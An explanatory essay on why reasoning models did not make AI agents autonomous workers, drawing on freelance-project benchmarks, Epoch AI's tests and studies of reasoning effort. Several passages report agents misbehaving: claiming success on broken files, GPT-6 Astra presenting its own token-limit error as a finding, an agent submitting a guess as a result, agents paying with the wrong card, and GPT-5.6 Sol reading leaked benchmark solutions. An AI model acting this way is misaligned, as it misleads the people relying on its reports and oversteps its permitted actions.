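# Why better reasoning did not by itself make AI systems autonomous digital workers

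## What added deliberation is and what was expected of it

Reasoning models are AI systems that write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. OpenAI announced an early and influential one, o1, in September 2024. Within months, such models were solving competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming puzzles that earlier models could not. Several prominent people in the field expected the same progress to lead to the digital worker, an AI system that could do a remote employee's entire job without supervision. No such system arrived in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, on a test built from paid freelance projects, the best system delivered acceptable work 2.5% of the time in 2025 and 15.8% in 2026.

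### How a language model deliberates

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates each token from all the text so far, including the user's question and whatever the model has already written, then adds the token to that text and repeats the process. The amount of calculation per token is limited, so a model that has to start with its answer can do very little calculation on a hard problem before answering.

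Deliberation is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, which researchers mostly call a chain of thought. It helps because the model computes what it writes next from the text so far, including its own earlier steps, so a later step can start from the result of an earlier one. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that answered at once gave 27. When the prompt included a worked example of a similar problem, the model first wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then added 6 to that result and answered 9.

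Probability notation makes the dependence explicit. Write x for the question, r for the whole run of intermediate steps and a for the answer. The model samples the steps first and the answer second, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) treats the two as one joint draw, which splits as follows:

p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

The last term is the probability of an answer given the question and the steps. Sound steps raise the chance of a right answer, but a mistaken step lowers it, because each step becomes part of the input once it is written.

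Wei and colleagues used two large models of the time to test whether the content of the steps matters or a model simply benefits from producing more tokens. In one variation, the model printed a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra tokens without any written reasoning. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as no reasoning at all, so the gain seems to have come from meaningful steps written before the answer. Problems with several steps benefited most, while accuracy on the easiest one-step problems barely changed or even fell. When the researchers read 50 chains of reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, a little under half contained only a minor slip, such as an arithmetic error or a missing step. The rest showed a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent.

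Deliberation also lets a model compare candidate answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without deliberation answered "sugar cube" and then justified each line. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, a candle and a coffee bean, and chose the coffee bean because the other two fitted badly.

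### From prompting to reinforcement learning

Before 2022, researchers had already trained models to write intermediate steps, sometimes called scratchpads. Wei and colleagues showed that a large model could do this without new training if the prompt included eight worked examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the technique raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, from 16% to 47%.

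But prompting a model of that generation for ever longer chains of thought brought sharply diminishing returns. The next advance came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to produce long, useful deliberation.

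OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which scored far higher than the company's earlier model GPT-4o. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, the average score rose from 12% to 74%. In simulated programming contests, the ranking rose from the 11th to the 89th percentile of human competitors. Two graphs in the announcement strongly influenced what people came to expect. They showed accuracy rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent deliberating on each question. Both graphs used a logarithmic scale for computation, so each further gain required multiplying the computation rather than adding a fixed amount. Still, the amount of deliberation had become something developers could adjust, a setting now usually called reasoning effort.

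OpenAI cautioned that beating experts with doctorates on a science test did not make o1 more capable than them in all respects. Human evaluators who compared anonymized responses preferred the preview version of o1 by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks.

OpenAI did not publish its training method in detail, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model under training writes 16 attempts at each question. A program checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs submitted code against test cases, without grading the reasoning that led there. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Leaving aside a separate reward for format, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts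 then score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training shifts the model toward the correct ones. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing to training.

During this training, the model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses grew much longer. It increasingly rechecked its work and tried alternatives, although nobody had supplied examples of careful reasoning at this stage. The word "wait" also suddenly became more common in its deliberation.

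The method depends on a verifier, meaning anything that decides whether an output is correct: a test, a proof checker, a person or another model. Mathematics and contest programming have reliable verifiers that are easy to run. DeepSeek's researchers gave writing as an example of a task that lacks one, and warned that when a model does the grading, the model being trained may find shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task well. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, which could not use a search engine or a calculator. The model also improved little on its non-reasoning predecessor at software engineering, where slow evaluations had held back large-scale training.

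### Agents, scaffolds and digital workers

A reasoning model on its own returns text. An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a browser, a command line or a desktop. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang describe the typical agent as little more than a language model using tools in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes a request, for example to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model declares the task complete or reaches a step limit. In a fixed workflow, by contrast, a programmer decides the sequence of steps in advance.

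The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Its details can matter as much as the model's reasoning. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent to fix real software bugs, the model kept making mistakes with file locations after the agent moved to a different folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only complete file paths, and the mistakes stopped without any improvement in the model's reasoning.

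A digital worker here means an agent that needs no supervisor. A remote bookkeeper who can answer any exam question about accounting still has to find the right invoices, recall what the client agreed to last month, notice that two totals disagree, ask about an ambiguous expense and deliver a file that opens. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges AI agents by whether the task ends in the intended state rather than by the quality of an answer. According to the paper, reaching that state requires a persistent workspace of files and applications, reusable procedures for recurring work, and routines for checking results and recovering from failure. As of June 2026, it still listed several structural weaknesses in these agents, including reasoning without a factual basis, errors that build up across tools, and memory that often depends on the context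 window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once.

### The expectations of 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the most detailed version of the optimistic case in June 2024, three months before o1. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that models already had much of the raw ability for office work but were held back by obvious, fixable handicaps. He wanted models to get onboarding, to be able to use a computer as a person does, and to think for much longer. He compared GPT-4 without onboarding to a bright new hire who had arrived five minutes ago and read none of the company's documents. To explain longer thinking, he compared tokens to the words of an inner monologue, at about 100 a minute. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of thought, while millions would be equivalent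 to months. He suggested that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and to correct its own errors.

He expected the result to be "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker", which would join a company, message its colleagues and go away for weeks to finish a project. He had some evidence that such handicaps could be removed. On a benchmark of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and 14 to 23% with the scaffold of a product called Devin. His target date was 2027, so the disappointments of 2025 do not refute his forecast. He also allowed that the changes might not go far enough and might leave the world with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

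Reasoning models closely matched one part of this plan. They used reinforcement learning to produce longer chains of thought with more self-correction, much as Aschenbrenner had proposed. They did not by themselves address onboarding or computer use. Some readers of the o1 results still expected a great deal from deliberation alone. According to *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the ability to use more computing time to make better decisions "removes one of the last hard barriers to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which can do most of the cognitive work people do.

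Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known forecast in January 2025. His *Reflections* opened with the arrival of models capable of complex reasoning. He went on to write that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that these would "materially change the output of companies". Altman hedged with "may" and "first", and an agent can change what a company produces without being able to do anyone's job alone, but many people took "join the workforce" to mean that agents would work as employees do. Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI was more doubtful, forecasting that economically valuable abilities would lag behind pure reasoning.

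In *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the writer Cal Newport later returned to Altman's prediction and found no similarly successful agents outside coding. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

### Usefulness, autonomy and bottlenecks

Deliberation made models more useful, above all in mathematics and programming. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Programming suits agents particularly well because automated tests can check the code, and an agent can use each failure to guide its next attempt.

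The record for 2025 does not support the other claim, that deliberation turned models into autonomous workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, concludes that agents could not yet handle the range of complex tasks and long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs. Even in programming, Anthropic still regarded human review as crucial. An assistant can be useful despite serious gaps because the person using it supplies the background, catches odd results and asks the client what was meant. An agent working without that person has to do all of this itself.

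This is where the idea of a bottleneck comes in. A bottleneck is the input to a task that limits the result, so that improving the other inputs adds little. A bakery with a single small oven will sell hardly any more bread if it hires faster bakers, because the extra dough waits on the counter. Better reasoning can be the faster baker. Five other inputs turned out to limit agents again and again:

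- Errors accumulate, because a job with hundreds of steps can fail through a single slip even when the agent gets nearly every step right.
- Knowledge may be missing, and no amount of thought will produce a client's price list that the agent has never seen and cannot look up.
- Agents often check their own output poorly and hand over a broken file along with a report of success.
- Memory is limited, so that on a job lasting weeks the early decisions and promises can drop out of the context window.
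- Instructions are often incomplete, since clients leave out requirements that they will still use to judge the result.

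## Paid freelance projects and a research institute's own tasks

The broadest test of agents working alone is the Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects on which AI systems did poorly in 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Clients had accepted and paid for most of that work, and evaluators can compare an agent's work with it.

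### Gathering the projects

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, sorts its jobs into 64 categories. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) advertised in every category that suited a standardized test and recruited 358 freelancers, who had completed 89 jobs each on average. The freelancers sold samples of their past work for about $41 apiece. Each consisted of the client's brief, the input files and the finished product, or deliverable, and the seller reported how long the job had taken and what it had cost. The researchers collected 550 samples and kept roughly 200 after several rounds of checking. They added a smaller number of less common projects, some of them found online and used with the makers' permission.

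The resulting benchmark covers 23 categories, the largest of which include video, computer-aided design (CAD), graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The average time is close to that of 275 completed Upwork jobs the researchers sampled for comparison, and more than twice that of earlier benchmarks of this kind.

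The automation rate does not estimate the share of all remote work that AI could do, because the researchers excluded some kinds of work. They left out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, and they made sure that each brief and its files contained everything needed to finish the job. These choices make the index easier than employment, and an agent that scored 100% might still be a poor colleague. Other exclusions made the index harder, because writing and programming were among the strongest areas for AI in 2025. The researchers dropped content writing because models could already do much of it, and back-end programming and desktop applications because evaluators could not easily inspect the results in a web browser.

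Only 10 of the 240 projects are public. Withholding the other 230 keeps them out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from examining most of the test. Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks in its catalog, labels its entry for the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info".

### Judging a result against the professional's

The automation rate is the share of projects where evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Each evaluator reads the brief, goes through the input files and the professional's deliverable, and then opens the AI's files alongside them. The evaluator gives the lowest of three ratings if a reasonable client would not accept the work, the middle rating if the client would accept it and it meets the brief as well as the professional's version, and the highest if it is also better overall. The top two ratings count as successes, and independent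 evaluators decide by majority vote.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found them inadequate, because a logo or an animation can satisfy every item and still look amateurish. The evaluators instead judge the whole deliverable as a client would. If the professional's accepted version left out something minor, the AI's version may leave it out too.

Evaluators gave the same verdict 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost everything fails. Two other checks are more informative. The researchers re-examined every deliverable that had passed, and two of them re-rated a random sample of 50 projects and found no wrongly rejected work. With a sample that small, they could conclude only that at most 5.8% of projects were wrongly rejected. Even half that error rate would have doubled the best score of 2025, though the great majority of projects would still have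 failed.

All this takes time and trained people. The Center for AI Safety later tried an automated judge, but it overestimated the success of two new models by a factor of two to three. People therefore still do the scoring.

### The 2025 results and how the work failed

The researchers tested six agents in 2025. Manus, a commercial agent, did best, completing six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 from xAI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic each completed 2.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5 1.7%, ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Professionals had charged almost $144,000 for the whole set, including $1,720 for the six projects that Manus completed.

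Evaluators had to justify each rating in writing. The researchers sorted the justifications from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of problem:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Drawings made of basic geometric shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Missing source files, a video of 8 seconds where the client wanted 8 minutes |
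| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house whose appearance changes from one 3D view to the next |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one deliverable can have several problems.

Many of these faults, such as an empty file or an eight-second video, are obvious even to a non-expert. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result or trying it out. Poor quality, the most common problem, is harder to interpret. An agent might recognize that its drawing looks childish and still be unable to draw a better one. The categories describe only the finished product, so they don't show how much of the poor work came from weak visual skills, clumsy use of software or stopping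 too early.

The few successes were mostly on projects that an agent could complete by writing code or text, or by calling a specialized generator. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and merged voice-overs with music. Manus produced two Halloween advertisements for Facebook from a client's recipe photographs, and Sonnet 4.5 built an interactive data visualization for the web.

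### A bathroom and six furniture layouts

In one project, a client wants a new bathroom and a furniture plan for an apartment, and supplies a scanned floor plan from the property register, photographs of the bathroom and a sheet of additional measurements.

For the bathroom, the client asks for three designs with a wall-hung toilet in a marked position. Each design needs at least three realistic images, one of them from above, plus a board of material samples and an editable 3D model. For the apartment, the client asks for six furniture layouts, each as a separate drawing, and one CAD file of all six. The freelancer must then choose a final layout and draw the lighting, the electrical points, the floor finishes and the installation of the toilet. The client also wants the scanned plan traced to scale as a clean CAD drawing.

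Much of the difficulty lies in making the items agree, and no single item requires anything like competition mathematics. The scanned plan is metric, while the furniture drawings must give dimensions in feet and inches. If the agent misreads the position of one wall, the mistake carries into the layouts and then into the lighting and electrical plans. The bathroom images must match the 3D model, because a client who likes the images will want to build from the model.

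GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that the Center for AI Safety tested in July 2026, failed on this point. It delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface materials. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 did better. Fable 5 produced the most accurate plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three, but a client would still have rejected its work.

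A second example came closer to acceptance. The client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but a close look showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. The automation rate counts a near miss like this as a failure, just like an empty file, so Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables and say which came closer to acceptance. Newer models generally ranked higher in these comparisons even in 2025, when all of them failed almost every project.

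### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

The score then rose quickly:

| System | Date | Automation rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before July 2026 | 4.17% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 20.8% | Anthropic |
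| Claude Opus 5.5 | by October 2026 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The first figure for Fable 5 was slightly different. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported 16.1%, but this covered only 218 of the projects because US export controls had interrupted the run. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of every other model at the time.

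Other things besides the model changed between October 2025 and July 2026. In the first round, some agents ran in their makers' own products. Others used either a Scale AI scaffold that let them operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard, or OpenHands, which works through a command line. Desktop sessions ended after one hour by default. GPT-5 did better with the command line (1.7%) than with the desktop (0.8%). The difference is only two projects, but it fits the researchers' impression that models could not yet use a desktop well.

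For the July run, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its maker's commercial coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, and gave it control of a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications for tasks such as 3D modeling and video editing. Each project could take up to 24 hours and use a powerful graphics processor. The models worked at high reasoning effort, with a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent criticized each draft and sent it back for revision.

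The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better working conditions. The Center did not publish scores for the 2025 agents under the new conditions, which would have separated the two effects. Conditions differed less within the July run. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3% with the same time limit and kind of setup as Fable 5, so Fable 5's lead is probably due in large part to the model, although it also had a larger budget.

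A larger budget alone would probably have done little for the agents of 2025, because extra money helps only an agent that can tell its work still needs fixing. The agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and none spent more than $30. Most stopped long before reaching $30, often with obvious faults in the work.

The latest jump is harder to explain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists scores for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 but does not attribute the rise to the model or to the setup. A higher reasoning-effort setting does not seem to be the reason, because Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at "high" effort, while the older models ran at their highest available setting.

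On the same page, the score for reading charts without tools rose from 44.8% to 73.4% between the two versions, and the score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, rose from 31.4% to 51.4%. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, rose less, from 65.6% to 74.2%. Anthropic also describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing 3D objects and lists animations and videos among its uses, and the index has many projects of these kinds. This pattern is consistent with better visual skills causing the gain on the index, but the scores don't establish the cause. Opus 5.5 had already reached 21.3%, which makes the step look a little less abrupt, and an agent that scores 41.3% still fails nearly six projects in ten.

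### Success did not fall with project length

Researchers often summarize an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. This measure depends on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which is generally true in programming.

The Center for AI Safety checked whether this holds for freelance work in general. It grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken and calculated each model's success rate in every group. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Models still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. They could finish other work in minutes, including some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

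This does not fit well with a simple account in which every extra hour of work adds another chance of an error that ruins the task, so that the success rate falls steadily with length. But an hour of human work does not correspond to a fixed number of steps for an agent. An illustrator may spend a whole day on a picture that a model produces with a single call to an image generator. Someone with a trained ear can quickly transcribe a short melody, but an agent may be unable to hear the notes at all. Errors may therefore still accumulate over the agent's own steps, even if success does not fall steadily with human hours.

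The data also have limits. The freelancers estimated their own times, and about one project in six has no time estimate. Fable 5, the best model in the July run, succeeded on fewer than 40 projects, so each group contains few successes.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Freelance projects come with complete briefs and go to strangers, whereas ordinary employees have to learn how their organization does things. Epoch AI tested AI on work of this kind in February 2026, when Anson Ho, one of its senior researchers, tried to hand over parts of his job. The AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

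Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's regular work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. This setup removes much of the onboarding handicap that Aschenbrenner complained about in 2024, at least as far as documents can.

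*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the results against the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Yet if a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

A model that scores 65% may have met the easy criteria, and someone still has to find and repair the rest, so two thirds of the work is not necessarily ready for automation. Hong and colleagues saw this in research planning, where models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that a researcher could run. In general, the models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 received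 many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a plain one.

GPT-6 Astra made the most telling mistake when it was assigned a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how many tokens those models could generate too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setting had caused them. A competent researcher would at least have asked why so many runs came back empty, but GPT-6 Astra had the figure and did not check the cause. Nothing in the error suggests a lack of mathematical reasoning ability.

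Epoch's test is small and reflects the standards of a single organization whose staff study AI for a living. It also omits a basic charting task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. AI can therefore take over tasks one at a time while its average score on the remaining tasks stays below what an employer would accept.

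Epoch ran the test again in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met the group's standard for employees. One of them was Fable 5.2, which had just completed 41.3% of the freelance projects.

### Beside the reasoning tests

By autumn 2026, the same models were scoring close to the maximum on some of the hardest reasoning tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems with answers a program can check. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way through unfamiliar environments. The same model completed 20.8% of the freelance projects and wrongly treated its own token limit as a discovery.

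Part of the gap between 97.6% and 20.8% comes from a difference in scoring. A FrontierMath problem has one answer, which is right or wrong. A freelance project can end in a folder of drawings, models and images that a client accepts or rejects as a whole, so one bad file can lead the client to reject a lot of good work. Such a standard can have a large effect. On Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria but completed no task to the required standard.

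Scores on mathematics tests and on the freelance projects do not always move together. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8% on the top tier of FrontierMath. GPT-6 Astra beat them there by almost ten points but led Fable 5.1 by only three on the freelance projects. Programming is much closer to mathematics than interior design is, but even programming scores did not exactly track mathematics scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra set a record across mathematics tests while trailing Fable 5.1 on software.

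Broad ability still seems to matter. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It also has the highest published automation rate on freelance work, roughly twice that of GPT-6 Astra.

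## The same agents given more time to think

Scores on the freelance projects rose for several reasons, so the rise cannot show how much deliberation contributed. A more direct test keeps the model, the scaffold and the tasks the same and raises only the reasoning effort. If weak reasoning is the bottleneck, the agent should then complete noticeably more tasks. In a large set of such comparisons from 2025, agents did worse with more effort about as often as they did better.

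### Thirty-six comparisons in 2025

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They mainly wanted to compare agents under standard conditions, but they also ran four of the models at two effort settings. Three Claude models ran either without deliberation or at "high" effort, and OpenAI's o4-mini ran at "low" or "high". Some benchmarks had two scaffolds, for a total of 36 pairs of results that differ only in effort.

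Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36 pairs. The paper's abstract puts this more strongly, stating that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. The detailed results don't quite support that wording, because accuracy fell in 17 pairs, stayed the same in 4 and rose in 15:

| Model | Settings compared | Accuracy rose | Unchanged | Accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
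| o4-mini | low, high | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none, high | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none, high | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none, high | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In 25 of the 36 pairs, accuracy changed by less than five percentage points, and the average across all pairs was a gain of less than half a point. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, a four-point change is a difference of two tasks. Kapoor and colleagues could afford only a single run for most combinations, so many of these differences may be due to chance.

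A few changes were much larger. On TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service test in which the agent looks up and changes flight bookings, all three models tested did worse with more effort. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 54% to 32% (27 tasks to 16). On programming olympiad problems, o4-mini rose from 30.9% to 58.0%. A contest problem includes everything the solver needs, while an airline agent has to find the booking and learn what the customer wants, so extra thought would plausibly help more with the contest problem. But there are exceptions to this pattern. With a general-purpose scaffold, o4-mini also gained 20 points at reproducing the results of scientific papers, which requires installing software and running code. Claude Opus 4, which was not part of the 36 pairs, rose from 30.3% to 64.8% on questions that require web searches.

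Kapoor and colleagues do not explain why higher effort helped in some cases and hurt in others, but their cost figures offer one clue. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $180 on the airline tasks without deliberation and $140 at high effort, even though deliberation adds tokens. It must have used fewer tokens elsewhere, perhaps by taking fewer steps and so looking fewer things up. This is only a guess, since a run can also be short because the agent went wrong early.

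The range of effort was also narrow. For the Claude models, "high" meant a limit of 4,096 tokens of deliberation, roughly 3,000 words. The results are therefore weak evidence about models that deliberate for much longer.

### Overthinking on software tasks

A possible explanation was already available. Earlier in 2025, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, had examined about 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported by users of open-source software. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment, such as an error message or a test result. They found three patterns:

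- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps writing more elaborate plans and carries out little of them.
- In rogue actions, the agent meets an error and then issues several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- In premature disengagement, the agent stops because it has convinced itself that the fix works, or that the problem has no solution, without checking.

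To measure these patterns, Cuadron and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score the log of each run for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10. They did not tell it whether the agent had solved the problem. Four experts scored 20 of the logs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

The score does not measure how much an agent thinks. An agent that thinks briefly, says the task is solved and quits gets a 10, while one that keeps applying the same failed fix gets a 0 as long as it waits for the result each time.

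Reasoning models averaged 3.5 on this scale and other models 2.2. Among reasoning models, each additional point was associated with a solve rate about 8 percentage points lower, and among the others, about 16 points lower. These comparisons are between different models, so they do not establish that overthinking caused the failures. Small models had higher overthinking scores than large ones, and they also tend to be worse programmers for other reasons.

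Better evidence comes from repeated runs of one model. At low effort, o1 solved 21.0% of the problems. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each problem and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%, and with three attempts it solved 30.3%. Picking attempts at random would have left the rate at about 21% on average, so the score helps identify successful attempts. This may be partly because an agent that gives up early gets a high score and has usually failed.

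In the paper's only direct test of reasoning effort, o1 did better with more effort, although the title suggests that agents should think less. At high effort, o1 solved 29.1% of the problems instead of 21.0%, and its average overthinking score fell slightly, from 2.77 to 2.43. The cost of running the full set rose from $400 to $1,400.

Switching the interface to native function calling helped even more than the extra effort. With native function calling, a model requests tools in a structured format that its developer has built in, rather than describing the request in ordinary text. The switch raised high-effort o1 from 29.1% to 47.7% and cut its overthinking score to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling accounts for the whole gain, because on another benchmark it raised o1 only from 36% to 41%.

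### Why thinking cannot replace looking

Suppose an agent has to make a program wait longer before cancelling a request. The time limit is in a settings file that the agent has not opened. The agent reasons that programs of this kind usually call the setting "timeout" and count in seconds, so it adds a line that sets "timeout" to 60. But the file calls the setting "max_wait" and counts in milliseconds. The program ignores the new line, and the agent reports that it has fixed the problem. Thinking for longer might have produced more candidate names, but opening the file would have shown the agent the correct name and unit in one step.

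The same point can be put in probability notation. Let x now stand for everything the agent has to go on, including what the model learned in training, r again for its deliberation, and F for the contents of the unopened file. The model produces r from x alone, so r contains no new evidence about F:

p(F | x, r) = p(F | x)

Thinking longer can still improve a careless guess by helping the agent work out what x implies, but it cannot take the agent beyond the best guess that x allows. If x leaves four equally likely names for the setting, even a perfect reasoner will pick the right one only a quarter of the time. Opening the file removes the uncertainty by adding F to the text.

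A wrong guess can also cause problems later. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that as reasoning accumulates in the context, it can distort how the agent interprets real feedback.

In their logs, Kapoor and colleagues found an agent running o4-mini that had to reproduce a study of several scheduling methods and report which one used the most energy. When it could not get the full simulations to run, it submitted its best guess based on how such methods typically behave, instead of reporting that it had no result. The model was at its low effort setting, so too much deliberation was not the cause.

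An agent should still sometimes think before it acts. Actions take time, and their results fill up the context window. Some cannot be undone, and Kapoor and colleagues also saw agents pay for flights with the wrong credit card. A moment's thought has smaller drawbacks. It also helps an agent choose which file to open and make sense of what it finds, and it reduces the errors that build up over long sequences of simple steps. But it is hard to know when to stop thinking and gather more information instead.

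### Newer models at several effort levels

The finding that more effort does not reliably make agents better still holds, but results from 2026 give little support to the stronger claim that it usually makes them worse.

In October 2026, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) tested eight recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The tasks, prompts and scaffold stayed the same, and only the effort setting changed. Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort. But on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, every model failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol's effort rose from "high" to "xhigh", it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

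These losses do not necessarily mean that the extra thinking did harm. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, and an agent that solves a task on one attempt may fail it on the next. On another benchmark, where they examined four runs per task, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

Some of the gains from higher effort were doubtful too. In SWE-Bench Pro, another test built from real software problems, the project's stored history could reveal the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "xhigh". The extra effort had led it to look around more, which is the opposite of analysis paralysis. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at "xhigh" dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%.

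Other evidence also suggests that current agents use extra effort partly to take more actions. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorted agents' reasoning by purpose. As effort rose, agents sometimes spent a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already knew, and a larger share on retrieving information, interpreting results, checking, and recovering from errors. The mix varied widely between tasks.

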